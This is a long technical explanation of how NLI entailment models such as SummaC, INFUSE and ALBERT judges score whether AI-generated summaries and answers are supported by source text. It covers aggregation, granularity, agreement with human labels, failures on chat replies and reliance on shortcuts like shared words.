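Once the answer consists of separate statements, the grader has to find support for each one. SummaC, the method that Laban and colleagues used on news summaries, does this by scoring every pair of sentences, and it works in the same way for an answer and a passage. They illustrate it with an article of four sentences and a summary of three, which produce twelve entailment scores:

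| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

For each summary sentence, SummaC keeps the highest score in the column, since one supporting sentence is enough. It then averages these three scores, which gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the third sentence, the average would be 0.985. When the model received the whole article and summary at once, it assigned entailment a probability of 0.91, even though nothing in the article supports the third sentence.

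The average of 0.67 would still pass a threshold of 0.5. Laban and colleagues avoid this problem by using labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each dataset. A grader who wants a support rate doesn't need the average, because applying the threshold to each sentence's maximum gives two supported sentences out of three and shows which one failed.

Laban and colleagues tried other ways of combining the scores on six datasets of news summaries that people had checked. Taking the maximum and then the average gave a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. Averaging at both steps gave only 62.8%, presumably because most article sentences are unrelated to a given claim and lower its score. Judging a summary by its lowest-scoring sentence gave 68.8%. That rule is logically stricter, but one mistakenly low score is enough to make it reject a good summary.

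Taking the maximum can fail in the opposite way, when a single score is wrongly high. Suppose each irrelevant sentence has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. An unsupported claim would then pass about 10% of the time with a passage of 10 sentences and about 70% with an article of 120. Real errors are not independent, so the true increase will differ, but a longer source still creates more chances for a wrongly high score.

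To make the result depend less on one score, Laban and colleagues also built a trained variant. It sorts all the scores in a column into bins of equal width and counts how many fall in each. With five bins, the first column above becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, because it has two scores below 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one above 0.8. The actual method uses 50 bins, and a small layer with one weight per bin turns the counts into a score for the summary sentence. The layer learned its weights from 10,000 artificially created examples. As before, the method averages the scores of the summary sentences.

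This variant reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on the six datasets. The best earlier method, which generated questions and compared the answers found in the article and the summary, reached 69.4%. SummaC also processed about 430 articles a minute on one graphics card, compared with 23 for the earlier method.

The trained layer's advantage did not carry over to other kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues tested both variants on a wider range of summaries, including those of scientific papers, government reports and meetings. The trained variant had an average AUROC of 60.5%, while the simple maximum reached 63.8% (random guessing would give 50%).

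The trained variant's scores are also hard to interpret on their own. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) used it to compare language models that turn structured data into text. On restaurant descriptions, the larger of two Llama 2 models scored 0.45 with the trained variant and 0.87 with a method that compares names. The 0.45 is the output of a learned function, not a count, so it does not mean that 45% of the sentences had support. Such scores can help rank models tested on the same data.

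### How large should the pieces be?

Laban and colleagues also varied the size of the pieces, or granularity. The table gives the balanced accuracy, in percent, of the version without a trained layer.

| Article cut into | Summary cut into | MNLI | MNLI + VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cut | Not cut | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Not cut | Sentences | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2 | 72.6 |
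| Two-sentence blocks | Sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| Sentences | Not cut | 58.7 | 68.4 |

The MNLI model scores about 14 points higher when it compares pairs of sentences instead of whole texts, while the other model scores about the same. The other model does worst when it has to find support for a whole summary in a single article sentence, which rarely contains enough information to support it.

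This gain can't be attributed to VitaminC alone, because the MNLI model is a RoBERTa-large and the one also trained on VitaminC is an ALBERT-xlarge, with different pretraining. The smaller models also differ in this way. The MNLI model is a DeBERTa and the one also trained on VitaminC is an ALBERT, so the small drop reported in the previous section doesn't isolate the effect of VitaminC either. A fair comparison would need an ALBERT-xlarge trained on MNLI alone, which Laban and colleagues did not include.

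*Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same ALBERT checkpoint and got a different ranking. Sentence pairs reached 75.1%. With the summary still split into sentences, combining the highest-scoring article sentences into one premise reached 76.1%, and using up to 500 tokens of the article reached 76.4%. Also leaving the summary whole lowered the result to 72.3%. Splitting the summary into units smaller than a sentence didn't help, scoring 71.4% and 73.3%.

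They also found out why their figures differed from the published ones. The SummaC paper describes using the entailment score alone, but its code subtracts the contradiction score by default. With the subtraction, sentence pairs reached only 69.0%, so separating contradictions from unsupported remarks this way can worsen results. Neither version reproduced the published 72.1%. Laban and colleagues confirmed to them that the thresholds for that result were tuned on the test data, which tends to make a result look better than it would on new texts. Other figures in the granularity table may have the same problem.

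For this ALBERT model, a sensible default is to split the answer into sentences and leave the passage whole if it fits. This gains only about one point, and the gain may not carry over to other models or kinds of text. Glover and colleagues found that longer premises made some other entailment models considerably worse. All six datasets consist of news articles, which tend to put the main facts first, so truncating an article at 500 tokens probably loses less than truncating a contract or a scientific paper would.

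A passage that is too long for the model's input has to be split. Schuster and colleagues studied this in 2022 with a T5 model trained on five datasets, including MNLI and VitaminC. With short statements, the model performed well on premises much longer than those in its training data, but its performance dropped sharply as they approached the input limit. For premises of more than 512 tokens, its F1 was 0.21 when the text was entered as a single input and its end was lost, and 0.41 when each sentence was scored separately. Models trained on whole documents are another solution, but they need document-level training data.

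### When the support is in several sentences

Taking the maximum score across passage sentences assumes that one sentence contains all the support for a claim. In the passage about the Eskwater bridge, the first sentence gives the opening date, 1931, and the second gives the date of the flood, 1974. If an answer says "The bridge opened in 1931 and was damaged by a flood in 1974", each sentence supports only half of it. Both scores, and therefore the maximum, should be low, even though the passage as a whole supports the answer. Splitting the answer into two claims solves this.

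Splitting does not help with "The bridge was more than forty years old when a flood damaged it", because this is a single claim and testing it requires both dates at once. A smaller problem is that the second passage sentence calls the bridge "it", so that sentence alone doesn't identify what the flood damaged.

Summary sentences commonly draw on more than one source sentence. Zhang and colleagues used word overlap to estimate how many source sentences each summary sentence combines. In the four collections they describe in most detail, 18% to 48% of summary sentences combined more than one. In at least half of those cases, the source sentences did not fit within a window of five sentences, so splitting the source into paragraphs would often separate them. In summaries of government reports and chemistry papers, they were usually spread over 15 sentences or more.

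Schuster and colleagues proposed scoring every sentence, joining the few with the highest entailment scores and the few with the highest contradiction scores into a short premise, and running the model again on that premise. They tested this method on confidentiality agreements, which average 80 sentences. One statement was that confidential information includes only technical information. A search for similar wording returned clauses that mention confidential information but neither support nor contradict the statement. The sentence with the highest contradiction score was the definition, which covers information "of whatever form". The highest entailment score went to a meaningless fragment, "You the subject-matter expert", because some sentence always ranks first even when none supports the statement.

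The second round raised the average F1 on these agreements from 0.415 to 0.511 with one sentence of each kind, and to 0.528 with five. When the model received only the evidence people had marked, it scored 0.782. That test was easier because it left out neutral statements, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the right sentences.

A fixed number of sentences will be too many for some claims and too few for others. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed INFUSE, which chooses the size of the premise separately for each claim. It uses the same ALBERT-xlarge checkpoint as SummaC. INFUSE ranks the source sentences and adds them to the premise one at a time, running the model after each addition. As long as the neutral probability falls, the new sentences are helping to show whether the claim is entailed or contradicted. When it stops falling, INFUSE discards the last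 sentence and uses the entailment score from the previous step. For example, if the neutral probability went 0.80, 0.35, 0.20, 0.26, the premise would consist of the three top-ranked sentences.

The ranking has to find sentences that support only part of a claim, but these tend to get low entailment scores. INFUSE therefore ranks each article sentence by the sum of its entailment scores in both directions. In one example, the summary sentence is about a police chief who resigned to appear on the BBC programme *Question Time*, and the article contains the sentence "He resigned from his post in order to make this appearance." With the article sentence as the premise, the score is only 0.003, because the summary sentence has more detail. With the summary sentence as the premise, the score is 0.938, which moves the article sentence up the ranking. The final verdict still uses only the scores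 with article text as the premise.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on two large groups of news summaries and five smaller collections. All the methods used the same ALBERT model, so these differences come from how each method splits the texts and combines the scores. The last column shows how many times each method runs the entailment model for one summary sentence and a source of 100 sentences, based on their formulas.

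| Method | Average AUROC (%) | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source, in chunks if too long, with scores averaged | 58.74 | 1 per chunk |
| SummaC, trained variant | 60.54 | 100, plus the trained layer |
| Second round with a fixed number of sentences | 62.56 | 101 |
| SummaC, maximum | 63.78 | 100 |
| INFUSE | 65.84 | about 204 |
| INFUSE, with summary sentences split into claims | 66.05 | more, depending on the number of claims |

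INFUSE beats the simple maximum by about two points but takes twice as many runs. Its premises averaged between 1.8 and 4.9 sentences, depending on the collection. The whole-source version averages over chunks, and most chunks of a long document are irrelevant to any one claim, so its poor result may not contradict Glover and colleagues. On the group with the shortest articles, the whole-source version scored 72.8%, almost the same as INFUSE (73.4%).

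INFUSE's scores also varied widely by type of text, which the averages don't show. It reached 80.5% on government reports but only 54.1% on chemistry papers, 53.2% on sets of news articles and 52.2% on meeting transcripts, where it was barely better than guessing. The five smaller collections contain only 563 summaries in total, so their individual figures are uncertain. Even so, better sentence selection evidently doesn't make up for a model that can't handle the subject or style.

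Splitting summary sentences into claims had mixed effects. It raised INFUSE from 54.1% to 59.3% on chemistry papers and from 71.4% to 73.9% on other scientific papers, whose sentences often combine several facts. On one group of news summaries, which copy more wording from the articles, it lowered the result from 76.2% to 73.3%. This probably explains why Glover and colleagues, who tested only news, saw no benefit from smaller units. Splitting also raised the simple maximum to 64.7% on average, about half the gain that INFUSE achieves without splitting.

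INFUSE can stop too early. If the next sentence in the ranking is unhelpful, the neutral probability rises and the method never reaches a useful sentence further down. Longer premises can also inflate the entailment score. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model one to ten sentences as evidence for summary sentences that people had marked as unfaithful, the average entailment score rose with the length of the premise. A threshold that works for single sentences may therefore be too lenient for longer premises.

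Claims that condense a large part of the source remain difficult for all these methods. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six scoring methods, including both variants of SummaC, on science-fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. For each claim, they retrieved the most similar source sentences and their neighbours, and kept the highest score. Including more neighbours made the scores steadier for some kinds of text. But the methods became less reliable when a claim resembled many parts of the source, as a one-sentence summary of a story does, because no short excerpt contains all the support for such a claim.

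## How well does the judge agree with people?

Two studies took ALBERT models trained on MNLI and VitaminC and tested them on the kind of text a question-answering system or chatbot produces. On sentences from long answers, the judge matched the human label about 80% of the time, and when it erred, it mostly accepted unsupported sentences. On chat replies it was too strict, rejecting about half of those that people accepted.

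### Sentences from long answers

In their 2023 study of Reddit questions, Chen and colleagues built SALAD, a dataset of human labels for answers that GPT-3.5, Alpaca and WebGPT gave to 100 questions. WebGPT is an OpenAI model trained to search the web and write answers from what it finds. For most answers, the model had received three or four document snippets of about 100 words each. GPT-3.5 and Alpaca also answered without documents, and the annotators checked those answers against the snippets WebGPT had found.

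Three annotators labelled each sentence as supported, partially supported or not supported. Chen and colleagues kept the majority label and dropped the 3.4% of sentences that had no majority, which left 3,857. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. To test automatic judges, they then merged "partially supported" with "not supported".

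They tested four entailment models, including the ALBERT-xlarge trained on MNLI and VitaminC. Like SummaC, the ALBERT model took the highest score over all the document sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent for ALBERT, for the best of the four models (a T5 with 11 billion parameters), and for one annotator measured against another. The first column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common label for that kind of answer.

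| Answers by | Commoner label every time | ALBERT-xlarge | T5-11B | One annotator against another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, with its documents | 94.9 | 93.1 | 91.2 | 93.1 |
| GPT-3.5, with WebGPT's documents | 84.8 | 87.1 | 81.3 | 90.5 |
| GPT-3.5, with documents people found | 73.4 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 88.2 |
| Alpaca, with WebGPT's documents | 61.1 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5, without documents | 78.1 | 68.6 | 77.5 | 86.4 |
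| Alpaca, without documents | 77.4 | 72.9 | 82.3 | 85.9 |
| Average | 78.3 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 88.6 |

ALBERT did well for its size. T5 has over 180 times as many parameters but averaged only 2.4 points more, and ALBERT scored higher than T5 in the first three rows. The other two entailment models, both versions of RoBERTa-large, averaged 72.8% and 76.2%. Guessing at random in the right proportions would score 68.0%.

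On average, ALBERT scores only two points higher than a baseline that always picks the more common label in each row. That baseline is hard to beat because it requires knowing in advance that "supported" is more common in the first four rows and "unsupported" in the last two. Answering "supported" for all 3,857 sentences would be right 59% of the time.

The gap between the judge and people is harder to determine. According to the paper's introduction, the models fall 15% short of human agreement in accuracy, but the paper's table shows gaps of 6 points for T5 and 8 for ALBERT. Those smaller figures probably understate the gap, because annotators were compared with each other, while the models were scored against the majority label, which is less noisy than any one person's. If pairs of annotators agree 88.6% of the time on a yes-or-no label, about 17% of sentences have one dissenter among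 the three annotators, and each annotator matches the majority about 94% of the time. By that measure, ALBERT is 14 points behind. As with MNLI, this comparison slightly overstates how well people do.

Chen and colleagues also report F1 scores, which average 54.1 for ALBERT, 60.1 for T5 and 71.2 for people. These averages shouldn't be compared directly, because in the two rows without documents, the models' scores must refer to supported sentences and people's to unsupported ones. In the four rows with documents, where every score refers to unsupported sentences, the averages are 54.3 for ALBERT, 58.7 for T5 and 62.4 for people. So people aren't very consistent at identifying unsupported sentences either. On WebGPT's answers, where only about 5% of sentences are unsupported, one annotator's choices scored an F1 of 49.9 against another's.

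Accuracy and F1 together imply that, across all the sentences, ALBERT accepted about 90% of the supported ones and rejected about 65% of the unsupported ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. On WebGPT's answers, ALBERT's accuracy was 93.1%, but it caught only about 9 of the 33 unsupported sentences. It also accepted roughly a third of the unsupported sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote without documents, which is why it did so much worse there than always choosing the more common label would have.

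Some of these acceptances may have been correct. Chen and colleagues rechecked 107 sentences labelled "not supported" from answers written with documents and found that 15 of the labels were annotation errors. But they chose each model's threshold on the test sentences, which makes every model look somewhat better than it would on new answers.

### The same judge on other answers

A later test suggests that this last problem did not distort ALBERT's result much. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small fact-checking model trained on synthetic errors, also tests an ALBERT-xlarge judge with SummaC's simple maximum and a fixed threshold. On half of a set of long answers that appears to be SALAD, the judge's balanced accuracy was 77.6%, almost the same as the 77.5% given by the acceptance and rejection rates worked out above. Choosing the threshold on the other half of the answers raised the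 result to 82.0%, close to GPT-4's 83.1% at the time.

SALAD is one of the easier tests. *MiniCheck* covers ten datasets, nearly all made up of sentences that language models or other text generators wrote and people checked. The ALBERT judge averaged 67.9% on these datasets.

| Text | ALBERT-xlarge judge (balanced accuracy, %) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers matched with evidence afterwards (REVEAL) | 85.3 | 87.8 |
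| Long answers (LFQA) | 77.6 | 83.1 |
| Summaries of council meetings | 71.0 | 79.9 |
| Answers from search engines (ClaimVerify) | 69.7 | 67.6 |
| Answers to questions written by experts (ExpertQA) | 55.2 | 59.2 |
| Older summaries of CNN news | 51.1 | 66.7 |

All eight language models tested, and all the specialized judges, scored only between 52% and 60% on the experts' questions, so the difficulty may lie partly in the labels or the evidence. On the CNN summaries, the threshold was a large part of the problem, because tuning it raised ALBERT's score from 51.1% to 63.0%. A developer can't use the figure from SALAD, or from any other single dataset, to judge how well the model agrees with people on a particular system's answers. Labelling a few hundred of that system's answers would be much more informative.

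People also disagree for reasons that no judge could remove. In *MiniCheck*, three researchers labelled 80 pairs of documents and claims, then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, their individual labels matched the final ones 85% of the time on one half of the pairs and 88% on the other. One claim was that a woman had lived with and later married a man in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge, but the document only mentioned the couple living there after the wedding. Most readers would guess that they also married there, but whether the document supports the claim depends on how much guessing the labelling rules allow.

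### Replies in a conversation

The sentences in SALAD mostly state facts. Conversation mixes facts with greetings, opinions and questions, and the judge performs much worse on it. In *Rome was built in 1776*, a study from Amazon's Alexa group, Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) tested the smaller ALBERT-base on chat replies. The replies came from versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that the researchers had trained on human conversations about Wikipedia topics. At each turn, GPT-2 received the conversation so far and some Wikipedia text to draw on.

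Annotators first rated whether each reply suited the conversation and whether it contained anything to verify. In a large set labelled by crowdworkers, a third of the suitable replies contained nothing to verify, such as "I like poutine and chili cheese fries too". Santhanam and colleagues removed these replies before testing the judges. In ordinary use a grader would have to do the same, because a passage cannot entail a chatbot's food preferences and each such reply would otherwise lower the support rate.

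The crowdworkers barely agreed on which of the remaining replies were consistent with the Wikipedia text (alpha 0.15). Santhanam and colleagues therefore had three in-house annotators label a smaller set of 584 replies from the smallest GPT-2, each written from the right Wikipedia sentence. They agreed far better (alpha 0.80). An automatic judge's verdict of "refuted" or "not enough information" counted as inconsistent. The table gives percentages, and the last column is the mean of the other two.

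| Judge and training data | Consistent replies accepted | Inconsistent replies rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, MNLI | 43.1 | 93.0 | 68.1 |
| ALBERT-base, MNLI and VitaminC | 48.5 | 87.6 | 68.1 |
| ALBERT-base, VitaminC | 50.7 | 87.6 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-base, VitaminC and FEVER | 53.4 | 85.2 | 69.3 |
| FactCC, a BERT model for summaries | 73.0 | 41.1 | 57.1 |
| BERT-base, Conv-FEVER | 99.8 | 4.6 | 52.2 |

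The ALBERT model trained on both MNLI and VitaminC found 87.6% of the inconsistent replies but accepted only 48.5% of the consistent ones. Adding VitaminC to MNLI made the model more lenient, but balanced accuracy stayed at 68.1%, so the judge was no better at telling the two kinds of reply apart.

In this set, the judge's acceptances were much more reliable than its rejections. Of the replies it accepted, 93.2% were consistent, but only 32.5% of those it rejected were inconsistent. Both percentages depend on how common inconsistent replies are, and the ratio of consistent to inconsistent replies is about 6 to 1 in the paper's text but about 3.5 to 1 in its results table. The rates in the table above are therefore safer to rely on than any counts.

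Results on the larger set were worse when the Wikipedia text came from an automatic retriever. The same ALBERT model's F1 for consistent replies ranged from 54 to 75 with the right sentence and from 30 to 55 with a retrieved passage, depending on the version of GPT-2 and how it generated text. Some of that drop comes from the metric itself, because F1 for consistent replies tends to fall when fewer replies are consistent. The crowdworkers' labels are also weak evidence, but the drop still matters because a judge normally has to work with retrieved passages.

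### How an opinion sinks a supported fact

The entailment models answered "not enough information" 58% of the time, so this label must account for most of their rejections. In one example, two people are talking about pies, and the Wikipedia sentence lists what people often serve with pecan pie: whipped cream, vanilla ice cream or hard sauce. GPT-2 replies that this is interesting, that it loves pecan pie, and that the pie often comes with those three things, copying the list word for word. The annotators called the reply consistent, but all four ALBERT models answered "not enough information".

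The models were right by the definition of entailment, since nothing in an encyclopedia shows that the speaker loves pecan pie. The annotators judged only whether the reply got the facts in the sentence right. The models judged replies correctly when they contained only the fact. For example, every model accepted a copied sentence about the Australian word "bushwalking".

A grader can't solve this by counting "not enough information" as a pass, because the models can give that label to both harmless opinions and made-up facts. In another conversation, someone asks when Dylan's Candy Bar was founded. The Wikipedia sentence only names the owner, but GPT-2 replies that the shop dates from the late 1800s. All four ALBERT models gave this made-up date the same label as the pecan-pie reply.

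The same tendency can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. One reply expresses love for the film *Taxi* and dates it to 2005, though the supplied sentence gives 2004. The three ALBERT models trained on VitaminC answered "not enough information", which counted as a correct rejection. But the opinion alone could have produced that answer, so it doesn't show that they detected the wrong year. The model trained only on MNLI did label the reply inconsistent.

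Steen, Opitz and colleagues showed in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (2023) that the problem goes beyond a few odd replies. They used the word "I" as a rough sign of a personal statement and measured how its presence correlated with human labels and with the judges' scores. In a dialogue dataset called Q2, the correlation was −0.03 with the human labels, −0.32 with the scores of an entailment model built on DeBERTa, a newer encoder, and −0.40 with those of a T5 with 11 billion parameters. The much larger T5 was therefore no less affected by opinions than the DeBERTa model.

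This probably explains much of the difference between the two ALBERT results. Chat replies often contain an opinion, and Santhanam and colleagues gave the judge each reply whole. SALAD's explanatory answers contain less small talk, and Chen and colleagues judged them sentence by sentence. They also used a threshold of 0.2 for ALBERT, which accepts more sentences than taking the most probable label does. Their ALBERT was also the larger version, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

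### Teaching the judge to ignore small talk

Santhanam and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a new judge on conversations. They took 68,957 replies that people had each written from a Wikipedia sentence and assumed all were consistent with it. They then automatically made about 319,000 inconsistent examples by pairing replies with the wrong sentences, inserting "not", or swapping a name or date. They called the resulting dataset Conv-FEVER and used it to further train a BERT model already trained on FEVER.

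The new judge accepted the pecan-pie reply, but it also accepted almost everything else. It detected only 4.6% of the inconsistent replies, and its balanced accuracy of 52.2% is close to chance. Santhanam and colleagues emphasize its F1 of 88.0 for consistent replies, the highest of any judge they tested, but a judge that accepted every reply would have scored almost as well because most replies were consistent. The artificial errors were presumably too unlike the ones GPT-2 makes. For example, random pairings usually change the subject completely.

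Steen and colleagues made a smaller change that worked better. They started from a DeBERTa model with about 350 million parameters, already trained on MNLI, FEVER and three other entailment datasets. They wrote ten phrases that shouldn't affect a verdict, including "I love that!", "I think" and "I am not sure, but". They then put a randomly chosen phrase in front of each hypothesis in ANLI, a deliberately difficult entailment dataset, and left the label unchanged. Training on the altered and original pairs, 325,730 in all, taught the model to ignore such phrases.

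They also changed how they calculated a score from the model's output. They subtracted the contradiction probability from the entailment probability, as the script in RL4LMs does. They then ran the model 15 times on each pair, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and averaged the scores. This technique, called Monte Carlo dropout, is similar to averaging the scores of several slightly different models.

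They measured the modified model's AUROC on nine of the datasets in *TRUE*. The table gives the AUROC in percent for the original DeBERTa model and for the model with all three changes, followed by the effect of each change on its own.

| Test set | Original | All three changes | Subtraction alone | Added phrases alone | Averaging alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 (dialogue) | 79.8 | 89.4 | +6.5 | +4.2 | 0.0 |
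| DialFact (dialogue) | 81.8 | 92.5 | +9.1 | +3.3 | +1.3 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 80.4 | 79.3 | −1.1 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Average of all nine | 79.8 | 83.2 | +1.9 | +1.6 | +0.8 |

The model averaged 83.2, compared with 81.5 for a T5 about thirty times larger. It gained about ten points on Q2 and DialFact, and the correlation between "I" and its scores on Q2 shrank from −0.32 to −0.19. It did slightly worse on BEGIN, where the replies come from two text generators. One of them seems both to use "I" more often and to make more things up, so penalizing "I" improves a judge's results on that dataset for the wrong reason, and a judge that stops doing so scores lower.

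Most of the gain on dialogue came from the subtraction, which requires no training. Steen and colleagues found that about 2,700 supported texts had entailment scores near zero. The model classified almost all of these as neutral, like the pecan-pie reply, while nearly everything it classified as a contradiction was unsupported. The subtraction therefore helps with contradicted replies, but not with an invention like the candy shop's founding date, which is also neutral.

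The subtraction also does not reliably help with summaries. Glover and colleagues found that it lowered ALBERT's balanced accuracy on news summaries by six points, while Steen and colleagues found that it changed results on summaries by about a point at most, in either direction. A developer grading chat replies has good reason to try it, but one grading summaries should first test it on some labelled examples.

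The added phrases still helped once the scoring changes were in place. Without the phrases, the model scored 86.3 on Q2. When Steen and colleagues repeated the training ten times with only five of the ten phrases, the worst run scored 88.1, so the exact choice of phrases seems not to matter much. The model also learns to ignore "I am not sure, but", which is a drawback because a reader may care whether an answer was hedged.

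These gains are all in AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank supported replies above unsupported ones, not how many good replies would pass a threshold of 0.5. Steen and colleagues also didn't test ALBERT, though the method doesn't depend on DeBERTa.

### Answers from newer language models

The text in these tests came mostly from models that were several generations old by 2026. Newer models make different errors, which small judges seem to miss more often. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared several judges on summaries by older and newer systems. They did not test ALBERT, but three of the judges are small, encoder-sized models that do the same job. A language model first split the summaries into claims. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

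| Judge | Summaries by T5, BART and PEGASUS | By GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and others | Hard cases by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large (355 million parameters) | 73.9 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa (355 million) | 75.7 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million) | 73.2 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 75.9 | 75.7 | 65.3 |

Scores decline in the last column partly because those summaries come from *FaithBench* (2024), which deliberately chose articles whose summaries existing judges disagreed about. Nearly all the judges it tested scored close to 50% when grading whole summaries. The T5 entailment model of Honovich and colleagues, apparently the one that did best on SALAD, reached 50.6%, and GPT-4o reached 56.3%. *FaithBench* had used both judges to choose the articles, so these scores reflect the worst cases rather than everyday performance.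 The drop between the first two columns is more worrying, since nobody chose those summaries to be difficult for these judges.

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used a small DeBERTa entailment model to grade 1,800 clinical-trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One annotator rated 51 of them on six scales, such as the accuracy of numbers and the absence of unsupported claims. The rank correlation between the model's average entailment score and the overall human rating was 0.30. For unsupported claims, the most common fault and the one an entailment judge is supposed to detect, the correlation was −0.06, which is close to zero.

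The average entailment probability was only 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.25 for Gemini, although the annotator rated the summaries fairly high on most other scales. The judge seems to have rejected most sentences whether or not the trial record supported them. It compared each sentence with the whole record at once, which has worked badly for several other small entailment models. The low scores don't fit very well with Williams's suggestion that a plausible claim can get a high entailment score merely because nothing in the record contradicts it. With only 51 summaries and one annotator, the true overall correlation could lie anywhere from 0.03 to 0.53.

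Language-model judges from the same period agree with people much more closely. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three of them with two human annotators, who each labelled about 100 claims from AI search. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the first annotator on 90.2% of claims and with the second on 95.0%. The figures were 82.4% and 94.1% for GPT-5.2, and 80.4% and 90.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The first annotator was more willing to accept borderline claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that this annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. On 49 other claims, the two annotators had agreed with each other 87.8% of the time.

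## Why does the judge accept answers that only resemble the passage?

On the long answers in SALAD, the ALBERT judge accepted about a third of the unsupported sentences. Many of these errors probably come from shortcuts. Training rewards a model for using any clue that predicts the annotators' labels, and some clues work without comparing what the two texts mean. Take an invented passage: "The council sued the builder. The engineer has not apologized." None of these answers follows from it:

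| Shortcut or oversight | Unsupported answer |
|---|---|
| Using only the answer's wording | Some residents were unhappy. |
| Swapped roles | The builder sued the council. |
| Swapped entity | The council sued the engineer. |
| Missed negation | The engineer has apologized. |

Every word in the last three answers appears in the passage, so a model that relies on shared words would accept all three. The first answer shares no words with the passage, but "some" is typical of entailed sentences in MNLI. The best-known tests of these shortcuts date from 2018 and 2019 and used models older than ALBERT, so their error rates don't apply directly to the current judge. The tests are still relevant because the judge, an ALBERT model, was also trained on MNLI.

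### Clues in the answer's wording

Many of MNLI's writers fell into the same habits when they wrote a sentence for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right on 53.9% of one MNLI test set and 52.3% of the other, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reached 55.5% with a neural network, and their method did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

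Contradictions often contain negative words such as "nothing", presumably because negating a sentence is a quick way to contradict it. Entailed sentences tend to contain vague words such as "some", "sometimes" and "various", which turn a specific premise into a safe generalization. Neutral sentences often add a reason with "because". No single word reveals the label of many sentences, though. Among the five words most typical of MNLI's contradictions, the most common appears in only 7.6% of those contradictions.

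These results show that the shortcut is available, but a model that receives both texts may not use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test pairs into those their premise-free classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models given both texts scored 87.6% on the first group, 64.1% on the second, and 77.0% overall. It must have used the premise to some extent to do that well on the second group, but much of its overall accuracy came from pairs that could be classified without it. The second group may also be harder in other ways.

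Writing harder examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset of deliberately difficult examples, and trained RoBERTa on it. On the second and third rounds of test data, RoBERTa scored 43.3% and 43.0%. A version that received only the hypotheses scored 42.6% and 41.5%, so the premises added about one point.

VitaminC's paired evidence removes these clues more effectively. Schuster and colleagues trained a classifier on only the claims from the real revisions, without the evidence, and its accuracy was 50%, the same as always answering "supported". A similar classifier reached 61.7% on FEVER. But the combined ALBERT checkpoint was also trained on MNLI, where the clues still predict the label, so it may score vague answers too high and answers containing "never" too low.

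### Trusting shared words

Shared words are a stronger clue to entailment. In SNLI, an older dataset that MNLI builds on, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis made entirely of premise words is entailed about 96% of the time. MNLI has a similar pattern.

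McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs in which predicting entailment from shared words gives the right label and 261 in which it doesn't. They built a test called HANS to find out whether models had learned to predict entailment this way. HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs each, and every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Half of the templates produce entailed hypotheses, so a model that relies on shared words should score close to 100% on that half and close to 0% on the other.

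BERT-base did almost exactly that. After training on MNLI, it scored 84.1% on MNLI and accepted an average of at least 95% of HANS's entailed hypotheses in each of the three groups below. The last column shows how often it correctly rejected the hypotheses that don't follow, averaged over five templates.

| What the hypothesis takes from the premise | Premise | Hypothesis | Correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
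| The same words in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| A run of neighbouring words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| A complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

Random guessing would reject half of them. BERT did worst on swapped roles. It accepted every pair like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", as well as every pair like the first one in the table.

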